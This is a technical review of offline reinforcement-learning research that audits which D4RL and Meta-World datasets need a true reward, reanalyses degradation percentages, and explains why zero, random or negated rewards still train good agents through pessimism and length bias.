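Shin and colleagues wanted to test a method of preference-based reward learning that never runs the agent during training. The method collects preferences between pairs of short clips from the recordings and trains an ensemble of seven reward networks on them. The next pair to be compared is the one on which the networks disagree most. If a fraction $p$ of the networks predicts that clip 1 will be preferred, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for a four-to-three split and 0 for a unanimous prediction.

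After the last question, an offline algorithm trains on the recordings, relabelled with the learned reward. The states and actions stay the same, so a researcher only has to change the values in the reward column to run the negative control.

The audit's two trivial rewards were zero and the dataset's average true reward. Shin and colleagues used four algorithms to train agents on these rewards: advantage-weighted regression, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR) and conservative Q-learning (CQL). All four keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour in some way. The main table reports advantage-weighted regression, which they found to work across the tasks. Each score is the average of three training runs, with no measure of spread. The main rows are below, with the percentages from both versions of the audit.

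| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | "Random" | Degradation, 2023 (%) | Degradation, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3 | 45.9 |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3 | 66.7 |
| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7 | 27.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0 | 539.1 |
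| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 669.9 | 401.7 | 560.5 | −285.8 | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| hopper-expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| kitchen-complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
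| kitchen-partial | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| kitchen-mixed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

On halfcheetah-medium, an agent trained with every reward set to zero reached 95% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward. A learned reward that trained an agent to a score of 4,000 on this dataset would look excellent compared with a random policy, but the agent would score only 16 points more than one trained on a constant reward. On five of the ten HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets, agents trained on the average reward outscored agents trained on the true reward. The true reward made more difference in the mazes, nearly doubling the score on the smaller one, maze2d-umaze.

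### The degradation percentage

To decide which datasets were suitable for testing learned rewards, Shin and colleagues computed how much performance drops without the true reward. In the journal version, the formula is

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(GT - \max(AVG, ZERO, RANDOM),\ 0\big)}{GT - \min(AVG, ZERO, RANDOM)} \times 100\%$$

where $GT$, for ground truth, is the score with the true reward and the other terms are the remaining columns of the table. The numerator is the lead of the true reward over the best alternative, or zero if it has no lead. The denominator is its lead over the worst alternative. For maze2d-umaze the result is

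$$\frac{104.4 - 56.5}{104.4 - 49.5} = \frac{47.9}{54.9} \approx 87.2\%$$

which differs from the printed 87.3 only because the printed scores are rounded. For halfcheetah-medium it is

$$\frac{4096.0 - 3984.4}{4096.0 + 285.8} = \frac{111.6}{4381.8} \approx 2.5\%$$

The preprint's formula divided by the size of $GT$. That works badly when the true-reward score is near zero, as on halfcheetah-random, where a lead of 59.3 points over a score of 11.0 became 539%. The zero point of a benchmark's score is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every score would have reduced this figure to about 6%. The journal formula depends only on differences between scores, so such a shift would not change its result.

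However, the journal version uses the new formula only for advantage-weighted regression. Its appendix tables for the other three algorithms still divide by $GT$. On halfcheetah-random, BCQ scored −0.6 with the true reward and −1.5 with the average reward. The degradation is 133.9% in the appendix but 0.3% under the new formula.

### Why advantage-weighted regression on zero reward copies the data

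Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, built this algorithm from two supervised-learning steps. The first fits a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the return $R$ that follows from each recorded state:

$$V \leftarrow \arg\min_V \ \mathbb{E}\big[(R - V(s))^2\big]$$

The second fits the policy to the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to better returns than predicted:

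$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\ \exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Peng and colleagues derive the second step from a constrained problem. The agent should improve as much as possible on $\mu$, the policy that produced the data, while staying within a fixed distance of it. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\ \mu(a|s)\ \exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

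where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that in some state the recorded action is left 70% of the time, with a return of 1, and right 30% of the time, with a return of 3. The value of the state is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so going left is 0.6 worse than expected and going right is 1.4 better. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.55 for left and 4.06 for right, and the new policy goes right 76% of the time.

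Now set all rewards to zero, as Shin and colleagues do in an appendix. Every weight is then 1, as noted earlier, and the second step reduces to

$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a|s)\big]$$

This is the objective of behaviour cloning. In the example, the agent goes right 30% of the time, as in the recordings. In practice, a value network starts with arbitrary outputs, so the two methods become equivalent only once the network has learned to output zero.

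A constant reward gives the same result if all recordings that pass through a state continue for equally long. If some end sooner, the constant favours long or short episodes in the way described for Hopper and CartPole. For example, with a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, recordings that last 20 more steps from a state have a return of 18.2, and those that last 500 more have a return of 99.3. If half the recordings are of each length, the state's value is halfway between these returns. With $\beta = 20$, actions from the longer recordings then have a weight of 7.6 and those from the shorter ones 0.13, so the agent learns mostly from the recordings in which the robot stayed up.

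The scores fit this account. On all five Hopper datasets, where a fall ends the episode, agents trained on the average reward did better than agents trained on zero. If the two rewards were equally good, the chance of the same one winning all five times would be 1 in 16. On HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, the average reward did better on three datasets and zero did better on two. An audit that tried only a zero reward would have underestimated how well agents can do with a trivial reward on Hopper.

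### When copying is not enough

If training with zero reward makes an agent copy the data, its score depends on the behaviour in the recordings. An agent that copies medium recordings runs at a medium pace. The Maze2D recordings also contain competent steering, but towards goals chosen at random. An agent that copies them wanders, and on maze2d-umaze it scored only 5.5 points more than a random policy. The reward specifies the destination. If the recordings include one trip from A to B and another from B to C, an agent with an informative reward can join them into a trip from A to C, which Fu and colleagues call stitching.

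Shin and colleagues conclude that datasets of random or multi-task behaviour are the ones where a reward matters. The maze results support this well for multi-task data, but results for random data are mixed because the algorithm also has to be able to learn from such recordings. On hopper-random, advantage-weighted regression scored 123.3 with the true reward and 129.8 with the average reward. On flow-ring-random, the ring-road version of the traffic task, it scored −42.5 with the true reward and −42.9 with the average. CQL did much better with the true reward on the same recordings, scoring 968.9 against 512.0 on hopper-random and 13.4 against −23.3 on flow-ring-random.

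### The five datasets that passed

The journal version counts a degradation of more than 20% as significant and keeps five datasets for testing learned rewards: maze2d-umaze, maze2d-medium, flow-merge-random, halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete. The two maze datasets meet this criterion easily, but whether the other three meet it depends on details of the formula, the rounding and the training runs.

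The numbers in the column headed "Random" look like the scores of a random policy, although the formula treats them as results for a third trivial reward and the table's caption does not define the column. All five HalfCheetah datasets have exactly −285.8 and all five Hopper datasets exactly 18.3, and the same figures appear in the tables for the other three algorithms. Agents trained on random rewards with different algorithms and datasets would not all get the same score. The HalfCheetah figure is also close to the −280 that D4RL assigns to a random policy. For the two traffic tasks, the raw and rescaled scores that Fu and colleagues print imply random-policy scores of about −165 and 119, and the audit has −166.2 and 117.0. Hopper fits less well, with −20 in D4RL and 18.3 in the audit. The audit therefore appears not to test random rewards.

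A random policy is useful in the denominator, where it usually provides the lowest score. Without it, the degradation on halfcheetah-medium would be 56% instead of 2.5%, because the denominator would shrink to the 198 points between the true reward and zero. It does not belong in the numerator. On the merge task, a random policy scored 117.0 and the best agent trained on a trivial reward scored only 85.6, so the formula uses a lead of 43.3 points for the true reward instead of its 74.7-point lead over that agent. The formula also understates the lead on maze2d-medium, using 89.8 instead of 100.1. Both datasets stay on the list either way.

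Halfcheetah-random is a borderline case. Its printed scores give 59.3 / 296.8, or 19.98%, just below the 20% threshold, though the unrounded scores may give slightly more than 20%. The preprint used a different formula and a 25% threshold, and the dataset passed with 539%. The journal version changed both the formula and the threshold but kept the same list of five datasets. Under the new formula and the old threshold, halfcheetah-random would have failed.

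The kitchen scores have too few digits to support the percentages. Kitchen-complete and kitchen-partial have identical printed scores, yet the first has a degradation of 25% and passes, while the second has 0% and fails. Rounding can explain this, because a true-reward score of 0.333 and a zero-reward score of 0.25 would both print as 0.3 and give 25%. But kitchen-complete's place on the list then depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a point. Fu and colleagues' raw and rescaled scores imply a maximum of 4 for the kitchen tasks, so if the audit used the same raw scale, all of these agents performed poorly.

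Rounding can't explain the discrepancy for kitchen-mixed. The average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3, so the formula gives zero, but both versions of the audit report 16.7%. One of the numbers must be wrong. A true-reward score of 0.6 would give 16.7%. If the 0.5 is an error, a true-reward score of 0.30 and a zero-reward score of 0.25 would also give 16.7%. Since 16.7% is below both thresholds, the mistake might not have affected the choice of datasets.

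### Agents that failed on the true reward

The expert datasets have a degradation of zero, which Shin and colleagues attribute to the similarity between offline algorithms and behaviour cloning. They write that a trivial reward often leads to expert performance on expert data, but it did not with advantage-weighted regression. On halfcheetah-expert, where the expert scores about 12,100, the best agent trained on a trivial reward scored 511. The agent trained on the true reward scored 468, although the same algorithm had reached 4,096 on the medium recordings. On hopper-expert, all three agents scored under 620, while the expert scores 3,234. Training on the true reward, the positive control, failed on both datasets, so these zeros show only that the agents failed about equally.

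The derivation in the appendix can be used to check the training runs. If advantage-weighted regression on zero reward is behaviour cloning, its scores should resemble published scores for behaviour cloning. They are close on some datasets, such as hopper-medium, where the audit reports 964 and Fu and colleagues report 924, and the merge task, where the scores are 85.6 and 82.6. On medium-expert data, the audit's scores are much lower, at 587 for Hopper and 561 for HalfCheetah, compared with Fu and colleagues' 3,621 and 4,169. Differences between releases of the datasets may explain part of this gap, but *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* used a later release and still reports behaviour cloning scores equivalent to about 1,730 for Hopper and 5,180 for HalfCheetah.

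BCQ's true-reward score on halfcheetah-expert was also low in the audit, at 63.6, which is about 3 on the scale from random to expert. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports 89.9 on that scale for BCQ's official code. The audit does not explain the low scores, and a wrong setting or too little training could have caused them.

BEAR provides better evidence for the claim about expert data. On halfcheetah-expert, it scored 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the average and 10,628 with zero. All three scores are close to the expert's, so the recordings made the reward unnecessary in this case. The appendix shows the same for BCQ on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where all three scores are between 10,900 and 11,150.

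Even on halfcheetah-medium, advantage-weighted regression did not improve on its data. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) gives the recordings' average score as 40.7 on the D4RL scale. On the same scale, the audit's agents scored 35.2 with the true reward, 34.3 with the average reward and 33.7 with zero reward. The algorithm made little use of the true reward, so it is unclear whether a better algorithm would have gained more from it. The results for the other three algorithms help to answer this.

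### The same datasets with other algorithms

The table below applies the journal formula to the scores Shin and colleagues report for each algorithm. For kitchen-complete under advantage-weighted regression, it instead repeats their 25%, because the formula would give zero on the rounded scores.

| Dataset | Advantage-weighted regression (%) | BCQ (%) | BEAR (%) | CQL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87 | 81 | 32 | 75 |
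| maze2d-medium | 86 | 74 | 0 | 71 |
| flow-merge-random | 58 | 94 | 0 | 37 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 96 |
| kitchen-complete | 25 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 3 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 5 | 6 | 14 | 73 |
| hopper-medium | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Halfcheetah-medium and hopper-medium are poor tests of a learned reward with any of the four algorithms in the audit. Without the true reward, no algorithm lost more than 12% on halfcheetah-medium or 9% on hopper-medium. Even CQL, which scored 5,547 on halfcheetah-medium with the true reward, more than the recordings' average, reached 5,130 with a constant reward.

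The list of suitable datasets varies more with the algorithm. Only maze2d-umaze exceeds 20% with all four algorithms. It is the only one of the 17 datasets that qualifies with BEAR, while eight qualify with CQL, including halfcheetah-medium-replay, which doesn't qualify with advantage-weighted regression. BEAR's zeros on the larger maze and the merge task come from poor training, since its agents trained on the true reward scored lower there than a random policy.

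The effect of the algorithm is clearest on halfcheetah-random. With the true reward, CQL scored 3,141 and advantage-weighted regression scored 11. A robot that lay still would score about zero. Shin and colleagues later used advantage-weighted regression for their main tests of learned rewards, so on this dataset a learned reward could match the true one without the robot learning to run. Whether a reward is needed therefore depends on both the dataset and the algorithm, and a researcher who changes the algorithm has to repeat the audit.

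The audit also leaves out many D4RL datasets, including the harder ones in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. In Fu and colleagues' tests, behaviour cloning never reached the goal in the medium and large mazes, so advantage-weighted regression with zero reward would probably fail there too. Advantage-weighted regression also failed there with the true reward. CQL reached the goal in 54% to 61% of attempts in the medium mazes, so these are promising for testing learned rewards with CQL, provided it fails there without a reward.

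### Tasks that the recordings do not show

Shin and colleagues also built new tasks in which copying the recordings would not produce the desired behaviour. In one, the supervisor wants the ball to reach the goal of the medium maze without entering a forbidden region added to the middle. After 25 questions chosen by ensemble disagreement, the agent took a longer route around the region. A reward for getting close to the goal does not depend on the region, so this task also tests whether a learned reward captures more than the destination.

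A second group of tasks uses a maze without inner walls. The recordings show a ball moving between random points on a five-by-three grid. From these, the agent had to learn to circle clockwise or anticlockwise, stay near the top, or trace a Z or the digit 2. For the anticlockwise orbit, one of the researchers watched pairs of clips and chose the better clip in each pair. Six participants in a user study later taught the same orbit successfully. The results for these tasks are pictures of the ball's path rather than scores, so headroom can't be calculated.

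The third group modifies CartPole. The pole can swing in a full circle, and the cart can leave the visible area. Every episode lasts 200 steps, which removes the early ending that lets a constant reward train an agent on the standard version. The same 1,000 episodes of random actions serve as data for three tasks: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise. The table shows the average number of steps per episode in which the agent performs the desired behaviour with the cart in view.

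| Behaviour | In the recordings | After training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Clockwise windmill | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Anticlockwise windmill | 72.1 | 190.4 |

Shin and colleagues do not report agents trained on zero or constant rewards for these tasks. The recordings can serve as the control instead, because advantage-weighted regression on zero reward copies the data, and an agent that copies random actions should balance or spin the pole about as often as happens in the recordings. Compared with the recordings, the learned rewards increased the desired behaviour by a factor of 4.8 for balancing, 1.8 for the clockwise windmill and 2.6 for the anticlockwise one.

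The two windmill tasks also act as controls for each other. They use the same recordings but opposite preferences, so with zero reward an agent would train the same way for both. Its pole cannot spin both ways at once, so no single policy could have produced both the 128 steps in one direction and the 190 in the other. Since both tasks share the algorithm and the data, the difference in direction must come from the learned rewards.

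## D4RL and Meta-World: why wrong rewards can still train good policies

Copying explains how an agent trained on a worthless reward can match its recordings, but some agents do much better. The recordings in the hopper-medium dataset average 44.3 on the D4RL scale, and behaviour cloning reaches 53.3. When Li and colleagues set every reward to zero, their agent scored 94.0. When they negated the true reward, so that it penalised the robot for staying up and moving forward, the agent still scored 91.5. Their explanation is that offline algorithms keep the agent in situations that the recordings cover, and that in many datasets an agent can stay there only by doing the task fairly well.

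### A grid world with a key and lava

Li and colleagues first demonstrate the effect on a five-by-five grid. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. After reaching the key, the agent stays there and earns nothing more.

The data are 500 recorded episodes. In 100 of them the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the lava. Li and colleagues ended a recording when the agent touched lava or had not reached the key after 19 steps, so only the successful recordings last all 20 steps.

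Behaviour cloning, which here means taking the most common recorded action in each state, goes into the lava and scores −1.19. PEVI (pessimistic value iteration), a simple offline algorithm, gets the best possible score, 0.92, whether it is trained with the true reward, zeros, random numbers or the negated reward.

PEVI starts at the last step and works backwards. For an action that the data contain $n$ times at a given step, it estimates the value

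$$Q(s,a) = \text{average of } \big(r + V(s')\big) - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and the last term lowers the estimate for rarely recorded actions. An action that never appears in the data gets a floor value, which Li and colleagues set at least 1 below the lowest return possible under the reward in use.

Suppose all rewards are zero and $\beta = 0$, so the floor is −1. A recording that ends in lava contains no further action from that square, so the square and the move into it both have value −1. Every square on the route to the key has a recorded next action, so that route has value 0. Where the two routes split, PEVI therefore takes the one to the key.

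The agent did not have to discover this route, because a fifth of the recordings show it. Behaviour cloning that chose actions in proportion to their frequency would have reached the key about one time in five. With pessimism, the agent selects which recordings to follow by their length alone. The headroom in this grid world is zero, so an agent trained on a learned reward could get a perfect score even if that reward had captured nothing about the task.

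### Pessimism as a constraint

An offline agent cannot try an action to find out whether it has overestimated it. Offline algorithms therefore penalise actions that lead outside the data, and Li and colleagues prove that with enough pessimism this amounts to solving a constrained problem. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward attached to the data, whether right or wrong. Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the data contain no example of action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. If $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, the agent approximately solves

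$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0$$

Since $c$ is never negative, only policies that never leave the data satisfy the constraint. The reward then determines which of those policies the agent learns. Under a zero reward they all score the same, so the agent learns an arbitrary policy that stays within the data. Li and colleagues call this long-run tendency to stay within the data the "survival instinct".

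Behaviour cloning lacks this constraint. An action may be common in the data and still lead to a state where the recordings end, as the step into the lava does. The constraint rules out such an action because it also applies to every later step.

The proof uses the set of rewards that agree with $\tilde r$ on the data and take any value between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. Li and colleagues call an algorithm $R$-admissible if, given enough data, its policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover under every reward in this set. One such reward is $\tilde r - \lambda c$, which subtracts a large penalty $\lambda$ for each step outside the data, so an agent can do well under it only by staying within the data.

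"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" shows that nine offline algorithms are admissible, but its analysis assumes a finite number of states. A simulated robot has continuous joint positions and speeds, so it rarely returns to exactly the same state, and a neural network has to estimate which new states are close enough to the recorded ones. For such tasks, the proof offers a possible explanation but guarantees little.

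### Positive data bias and length bias

Staying within the data helps only if the policies that manage it are good ones. To measure this, let $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ be a set of rewards that someone might attach to the data. For each reward $\tilde r$ in the set, let $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ contain the policies that solve the constrained problem to within $\delta$: their return under $\tilde r$ is at most $\delta$ below the best solution's, and $V_c(\pi)$ is at most $\delta$. With $r$ as the true reward and $\pi^*$ as the optimal policy, a dataset is $\frac{1}{\epsilon}$-positively biased if

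$$\max_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}} \ \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)} \big[ V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi) \big] \le \epsilon + O(\delta) \quad \text{for all } \delta \ge 0$$

In words, even with the most harmful reward in the set, every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem falls short of the optimal policy by at most slightly more than $\epsilon$. The bias grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks and is infinite when $\epsilon$ is zero.

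Data from an optimal policy have infinite bias for any reward between −1 and 1, because the agent can stay within the data only by acting optimally. Suboptimal data can also be biased. In data with length bias, longer recordings show better behaviour. This happens when people stop runs that are going badly, perhaps to save time or protect a robot, so failures leave shorter recordings than successes. The policy that produced the data can be poor most of the time, as in the grid world.

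Good demonstrators, however, do not guarantee a positive bias. Li and colleagues describe an expert who occasionally takes a very bad action. A driver might, for example, steer into a ditch on one trip in a thousand, with the recording continuing while the car is stuck. An agent that copies the driver will rarely end up in the ditch, but training on zero reward does not teach an agent to avoid it, because the data include the car in the ditch.

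### The main theorem

The theorem puts the two parts together. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the agent learns from the wrong reward, then with high probability

$$V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon + O(\iota), \qquad \iota = \delta + \kappa(\delta) + o(1)$$

Here $\kappa(\delta)$ is the most that a policy could gain under $\tilde r$ by breaking the constraint by $\delta$, and $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as the dataset grows. A second inequality gives $\iota$ as an upper limit on the chance that the agent has left the data, averaged over time with more weight on earlier steps. The assumptions are:

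- The data cover the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit.
- Every reward in $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ lies between −1 and 1.
- The data are $\frac{1}{\epsilon}$-positively biased for $\tilde{\mathcal R}$.
- Some policy can stay within the data indefinitely.
- $\kappa(\delta)$ is never more than a finite number $K$ and shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does, and the data cover the best policy for the constrained problem.
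- The algorithm is $(K/\delta + 2)$-admissible.

The amount of pessimism this requires depends on the reward. With a zero reward, breaking the constraint gains nothing, so $K = 0$ and the algorithm only has to be 2-admissible. For other rewards, $K$ could be as large as 200 when $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the algorithm would then have to guard against penalties of about 2,000 per step outside the data.

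The assumption of positive bias already supposes that policies within the data are good, so the theorem adds only that a pessimistic agent will find one of them. Whether real datasets have this bias is an empirical question.

### Wrong rewards on 15 D4RL datasets

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including some 6,600 just to choose settings. They used five algorithms:

- Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC) considers the value estimates that roughly fit the data and judges each policy by the one that makes it look worst relative to the recorded behaviour.
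- Pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI) also uses a worst-case estimate, but without the comparison to recorded behaviour.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL), one of the algorithms in the earlier audit, lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.
- The decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts the next action for a requested return. It has no explicit pessimism.

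The theory covers only ATAC and PSPI. The 15 datasets consist of the audit's ten for Hopper and HalfCheetah, plus five for Walker2d, a two-legged robot whose episodes also end when it falls. The table gives ATAC's average scores over ten random seeds, on the D4RL scale.

| Dataset | Recordings | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
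| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| walker2d-expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
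| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards trained better agents than the true one. The length bias is especially strong there, since a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. The recordings last 457 steps on average, while agents trained on zero reward stayed up for 999.7 out of 1,000. An online agent with a negated reward would learn to fall over at once because, like a negative constant, that reward favours short episodes. Agents trained offline on the same reward lasted 997.6 steps.

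On the expert datasets, the wrong rewards cost ATAC at most about three points, which fits the prediction for data from a near-optimal policy.

The medium-replay datasets are more varied, so an agent has more ways to stay within the data, and not all of them are good. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC scored 24.3 points lower with random rewards than with the true ones, and 53.4 points lower with negated rewards. Li and colleagues count this as a case where offline learning needs a better reward, but the agent trained on random rewards still scored five times as much as the recordings. A learned reward that raised the score from 15 to 77 on this dataset would have a recovered share of zero, because random rewards do the same.

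PSPI's results on the same dataset show how the reward still affects the policy. With the negated reward, PSPI scored 31.0 and kept the robot up for all 1,000 steps in every run. On Hopper's original scale, 31.0 is about 990 points, roughly what a robot earns for standing still. The constrained problem should produce this result, because the agent first stays within the data and then chooses the behavior there with the least forward movement. On hopper-medium, PSPI scored 89.4 with the negated reward, presumably because those recordings contain no way to stay up for long without hopping.

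HalfCheetah has no length bias, since every recording lasts 1,000 steps. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, an agent can keep running indefinitely at either the medium or the expert level. ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and between 41.0 and 46.4 with wrong rewards, close to the score of the medium half of the data. The headroom of 45.1 points between the true reward and the best wrong one makes this dataset a useful test of a learned reward for ATAC. The dataset is useless for CQL and the decision transformer because both scored higher with zero reward than with the true one (81.2 against 75.2 for CQL, and 81.1 against 78.8 for the decision transformer).

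Li and colleagues' CQL results on halfcheetah-medium are also close to the audit's. On the scale used here, their agents scored 43.2 when trained with zero reward and 43.5 with random rewards, and the audit's agent scored 43.6 with a constant reward.

### Removing the falls from the recordings

In the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of each recording that ended in a fall. The theory requires this because a termination signal works like an absorbing state, so if the data include it, an agent can stay within the data by falling. With those steps deleted, a fall takes the agent outside the data. D4RL also gives no valid next state for these steps.

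Deleting the falls gives the agent some information about the task, because whoever deletes them has to know that falling is bad. It also means that the true-reward and wrong-reward scores in the table come from different data, so Li and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward with the final steps deleted. The table shows how much the deletion matters for some algorithms. Its last column gives the better of the zero-reward and random-reward scores.

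| Dataset and algorithm | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls deleted | Best trivial reward, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 77.2 |
| hopper-expert, CQL | 101.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| walker2d-medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| walker2d-medium-expert, IQL | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 |

Deleting the falls makes little difference to ATAC on these datasets, so its results stand. The deletion, rather than the change in reward, caused CQL's score on walker2d-medium to fall from 81.4 to 2.0, since CQL scores 2.1 on the edited data even with the true reward. Li and colleagues suggest that training became unstable without the signals that mark the end of an episode. On the edited walker2d-medium-expert data, IQL did far better with zero reward than with the true one, most likely because of unstable training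 or an unlucky choice of settings.

Li and colleagues report no runs with wrong rewards on the standard, unedited Hopper and Walker2d datasets, so a researcher who tests a learned reward on those datasets has to run the trivial-reward baseline themselves.

The wrong-reward agents also benefited slightly from the true reward through the choice of settings. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each combination of dataset and reward, and kept the one with the best true score. They then trained the ten reported agents with new random seeds. The agents used for comparison had the same advantage. The trials used two seeds and were sometimes a poor guide to the final scores. With random rewards on hopper-medium-expert, PSPI averaged 101.1 in the trials and 58.8 in the final runs.

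### Meta-World tasks that end in success

A good policy produces long episodes in Hopper but finishes quickly in Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or inserting a peg. Li and colleagues tested 15 Meta-World tasks. For each task, they used ten recordings of a hand-written controller and 100 of the same controller with random noise added to its actions. Each trained agent then had to reach 50 goals that were not in the data.

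The data have a length bias because of how Li and colleagues set up the tasks. A successful recording ends with a signal that works like an absorbing state, so the agent can treat success as lasting forever. A failed recording stops after 500 steps, and the data include nothing after that point. In the original Meta-World, every recording lasts 500 steps, successful or not, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias. A zero-reward agent can therefore learn more from one dataset than from another with the same robot movements.

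The table shows success rates for ATAC in per cent, again averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door-open | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| reach | 59 | 86 | 81 | 83 | 81 |
| peg-insert-side | 58 | 82 | 88 | 83 | 92 |
| push | 19 | 48 | 48 | 34 | 27 |
| pick-place | 15 | 38 | 35 | 35 | 24 |
| drawer-open | 88 | 72 | 35 | 41 | 69 |

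On the first five tasks, training with wrong rewards produced better agents than behaviour cloning. The random and negated rewards are a hard test here because they are never below zero. A failed recording of 500 steps therefore collects far more reward than a quick success, and an agent that only maximised its return would imitate the failures. To avoid this, the algorithm has to propagate the penalty for being cut off at step 500 back through hundreds of earlier steps.

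On drawer-open, bin-picking and box-close, behaviour cloning did better than ATAC whichever reward ATAC used, including the true one. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting or difficulties in optimisation. On box-close, ATAC succeeded 20% of the time with the true reward and 50% with zero reward, so a poor result for a learned reward on this task would not be evidence against that reward.

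Rewards mattered more for some other tasks and algorithms. When the arm had to insert its hand into a space, ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% with zero reward. On door-open, CQL succeeded in 82% of trials with the true reward but at most 12% with a wrong one. The decision transformer succeeded every time with all four rewards. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because it does not explicitly maximise returns.

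### Estimating the bias of a dataset

The formal definition of positive bias involves every policy that stays within the data, so nobody can calculate it for a real robot. Li and colleagues propose an estimate based on training runs:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\big\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\ 0\big\}}$$

$\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible true return, and the three other terms are the true returns of agents trained on the zero, random and negated rewards. For ATAC on hopper-medium, the lowest of the three scores is 91.5. Taking the expert's score of 100 as $\hat J^*$ gives

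$$\frac{100}{100 - 91.5} = \frac{100}{8.5} \approx 11.8$$

For halfcheetah-medium-expert, the estimate is 100 / 59.0, or about 1.7. On hopper-expert and walker2d-expert, even the worst agent scores above 100, so the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite. Li and colleagues mark exactly these two datasets as infinitely biased, so 100 is probably close to the value they used.

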